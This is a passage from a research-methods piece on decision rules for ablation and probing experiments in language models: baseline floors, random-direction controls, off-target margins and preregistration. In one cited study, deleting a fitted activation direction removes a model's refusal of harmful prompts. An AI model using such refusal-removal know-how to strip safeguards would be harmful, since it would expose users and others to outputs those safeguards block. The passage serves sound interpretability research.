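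Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in net accuracy. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, using five samples of calibration data for the compression. The two versions' average accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7 per cent of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. The team should therefore report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, along with the change in accuracy.

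Researchers rarely declare an equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical margin beforehand. A margin chosen after the experiment supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes the smallest margin its data would satisfy and uses it only to identify which effects the data exclude. In one replication this margin was 0.427 standard deviations, and the study treats that result as inconclusive.

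### A full rule for the 20-probe case

The team can replace its count rule with one that distinguishes the four readings. In this hypothetical version, every concept has 1,000 test prompts, half of them positive, from sources that the team didn't use to estimate the direction. The harmful and harmless prompts have matched vocabulary. All off-target tests hold harmfulness constant and use refitted probes.

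| Check | Requirement | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline floor | Before the deletion, each probe is at least 80% accurate | The probe leaves the panel. If fewer than 15 harmfulness probes remain, or if any off-target concept drops out, the result cannot be judged |
| Random-control margin | Fixed harmfulness probes lose at least 20 points more, on average, than under any of 100 variance-matched random deletions | Cannot be judged, because the team can't attribute the failures to this direction |
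| Refit ceiling | Every refitted harmfulness probe has a 90% interval entirely below 60% | Read-out disruption if any interval is entirely above 60%, otherwise cannot be judged |
| Off-target margin | For each of six other concepts, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy lies within 5 points of zero | Collateral damage if any interval lies entirely beyond a 5-point loss, otherwise cannot be judged |

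Suppose the two surviving probes score only 55 per cent on the matched prompts before the deletion. They had been relying on vocabulary, so the team drops them from the panel for missing the baseline floor. The other 18 probes average 90 per cent before the deletion and 50 per cent afterwards, while no random deletion lowers their accuracy by more than 3 points. If the two survivors had met the floor and stayed accurate after the deletion, the team couldn't have claimed removal, because a linear probe could still detect harmfulness.

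The first two checks are complete, and the verdict depends on the remaining checks. The table shows four possible results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Highest refitted harmfulness probe | Largest off-target loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (50 to 56) | 1 point (−1 to 3) | Removal, with the tested concepts preserved |
| 53% (50 to 56) | 14 points (12 to 16) | Removal with collateral damage |
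| 86% (84 to 88) | 1 point (−1 to 3) | Read-out disruption |
| 53% (50 to 56) | 4 points (0 to 8) | Cannot be judged |

The old count rule would have classified all four as collateral damage. In the last row, the interval is too wide because the team had only 150 usable prompts for one off-target concept. A team that relied on a significance test would have called that concept unharmed.

The team should still report the numbers when the verdict is "cannot be judged." *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a comparison even when the check on its experimental manipulation fails, but doesn't interpret the comparison as evidence about the manipulation. The team should also state in advance what it will do after such a verdict, such as collecting 1,000 more prompts once and then accepting the outcome, so that it doesn't use the verdict to avoid unwelcome results.

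The thresholds of 60 per cent and 5 points are judgements, and other teams could defend different ones. A team can base its thresholds on ordinary variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes using a margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale, twice the variation allowed between the best layers. A team can also use a probe's score on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If a probe reaches 58 per cent on a randomised copy of the team's model, a refitted probe that scores 58 per cent after the deletion has recovered nothing that the model learned.

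Before using the rule, the team should test it on simulated activations where they know the right verdict, including one case of collateral damage and one of concept removal. The count rule would have failed this test.

### Rules that researchers have used

In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) fixed such a rule in code before running a small reproduction of an earlier finding about refusal. The direction tested was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. For the test to succeed, deleting this direction had to lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts by at least 0.5 from the baseline and leave it at least 0.25 below the rate after deleting a random direction. Adding the direction had to raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts by the same two margins.

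Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40 per cent of the harmful prompts. This was below the 50 per cent floor Leung had set, so the refusal rate could not fall by 50 percentage points. The result under the rule was "no baseline refusal". Leung kept the threshold and moved to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which passed.

| Test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Baseline | Fitted direction | Random direction |
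|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts after deletion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of harmless prompts after addition | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

A second run with newly sampled instructions gave similar results. But the random control was weaker for deletion than for addition. Leung scaled the random vector to the length of the fitted one, which made no difference for deletion because deletion depends only on a vector's direction. The test also counted any answer that didn't start with a refusal phrase as compliance, and the rule had no off-target margin, so the test couldn't have detected a model that had begun to produce nonsense. Leung claims only that the direction is enough to control refusal in this model, which is a claim about behaviour, not concept removal.

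Li and Sreedhar trained small language models on text edited to contradict a grammatical rule. To account for collateral damage, they preregistered that a result would be unscoreable if the edit harmed unrelated abilities. One edit did so in two of three runs, so they voided its result, even though it would otherwise have confirmed their prediction. Across the study, 22 predictions passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable.

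They also had to account for related probes. When they changed every "an" before a word beginning with a vowel to "a" in the training text, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.00 on the target test of that rule and from 0.99 to 0.00 on a second test, which used adjectives. Three unrelated abilities stayed within 0.05 of their baselines. A simple count of failed tests would treat the adjective failure as collateral damage, but the adjective test measures the same rule, so its failure is part of the edit's intended effect.

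A random control can be too weak even when the researchers fix the threshold in advance. An unreviewed forum post describes a search through about 396,000 directions in a model's weights for ones associated with programming idioms. The search passed its pre-declared threshold for all 13 idioms, because none of 500 random directions did as well. When the experimenters searched as many random directions as real ones, the real ones scored only 0.7 to 1.8 times as high as the random ones, and the apparent success disappeared. In another test from the same post, 41 learned features seemed to match known concepts, but so did 23 random directions, and none from either group passed a stricter test. The forum automatically rejected the post under its ban on AI-produced writing, so its figures deserve caution, but simple arithmetic confirms the problem. If one random direction in 1,000 passes a threshold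 by luck, a single control will almost never pass, while a search through 640 directions has a 47 per cent chance of finding one that does. If the harmfulness team tries 640 combinations of layer and direction and keeps the most damaging, it has to run the same search with 640 random directions.

Ablation experiments appear to have no accepted standard for registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require any preregistration. The closest example is *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which set conditions that a model had to meet before each stage of an experiment on its internal activations. One stage ended before its planned causal test because the model had not passed the behavioural screen. The study reviewed 20 earlier papers and found precedents for random directions, matched magnitudes, shuffled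 controls and preregistration, but no paper that combined all of the study's own restrictions.

A team could start from Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, which covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the decision rule and a history of pilot tests. For an ablation plan, the team would also have to specify how it estimates the direction, which layers and tokens it ablates, whether it uses zero or mean ablation, and how it refits its probes.
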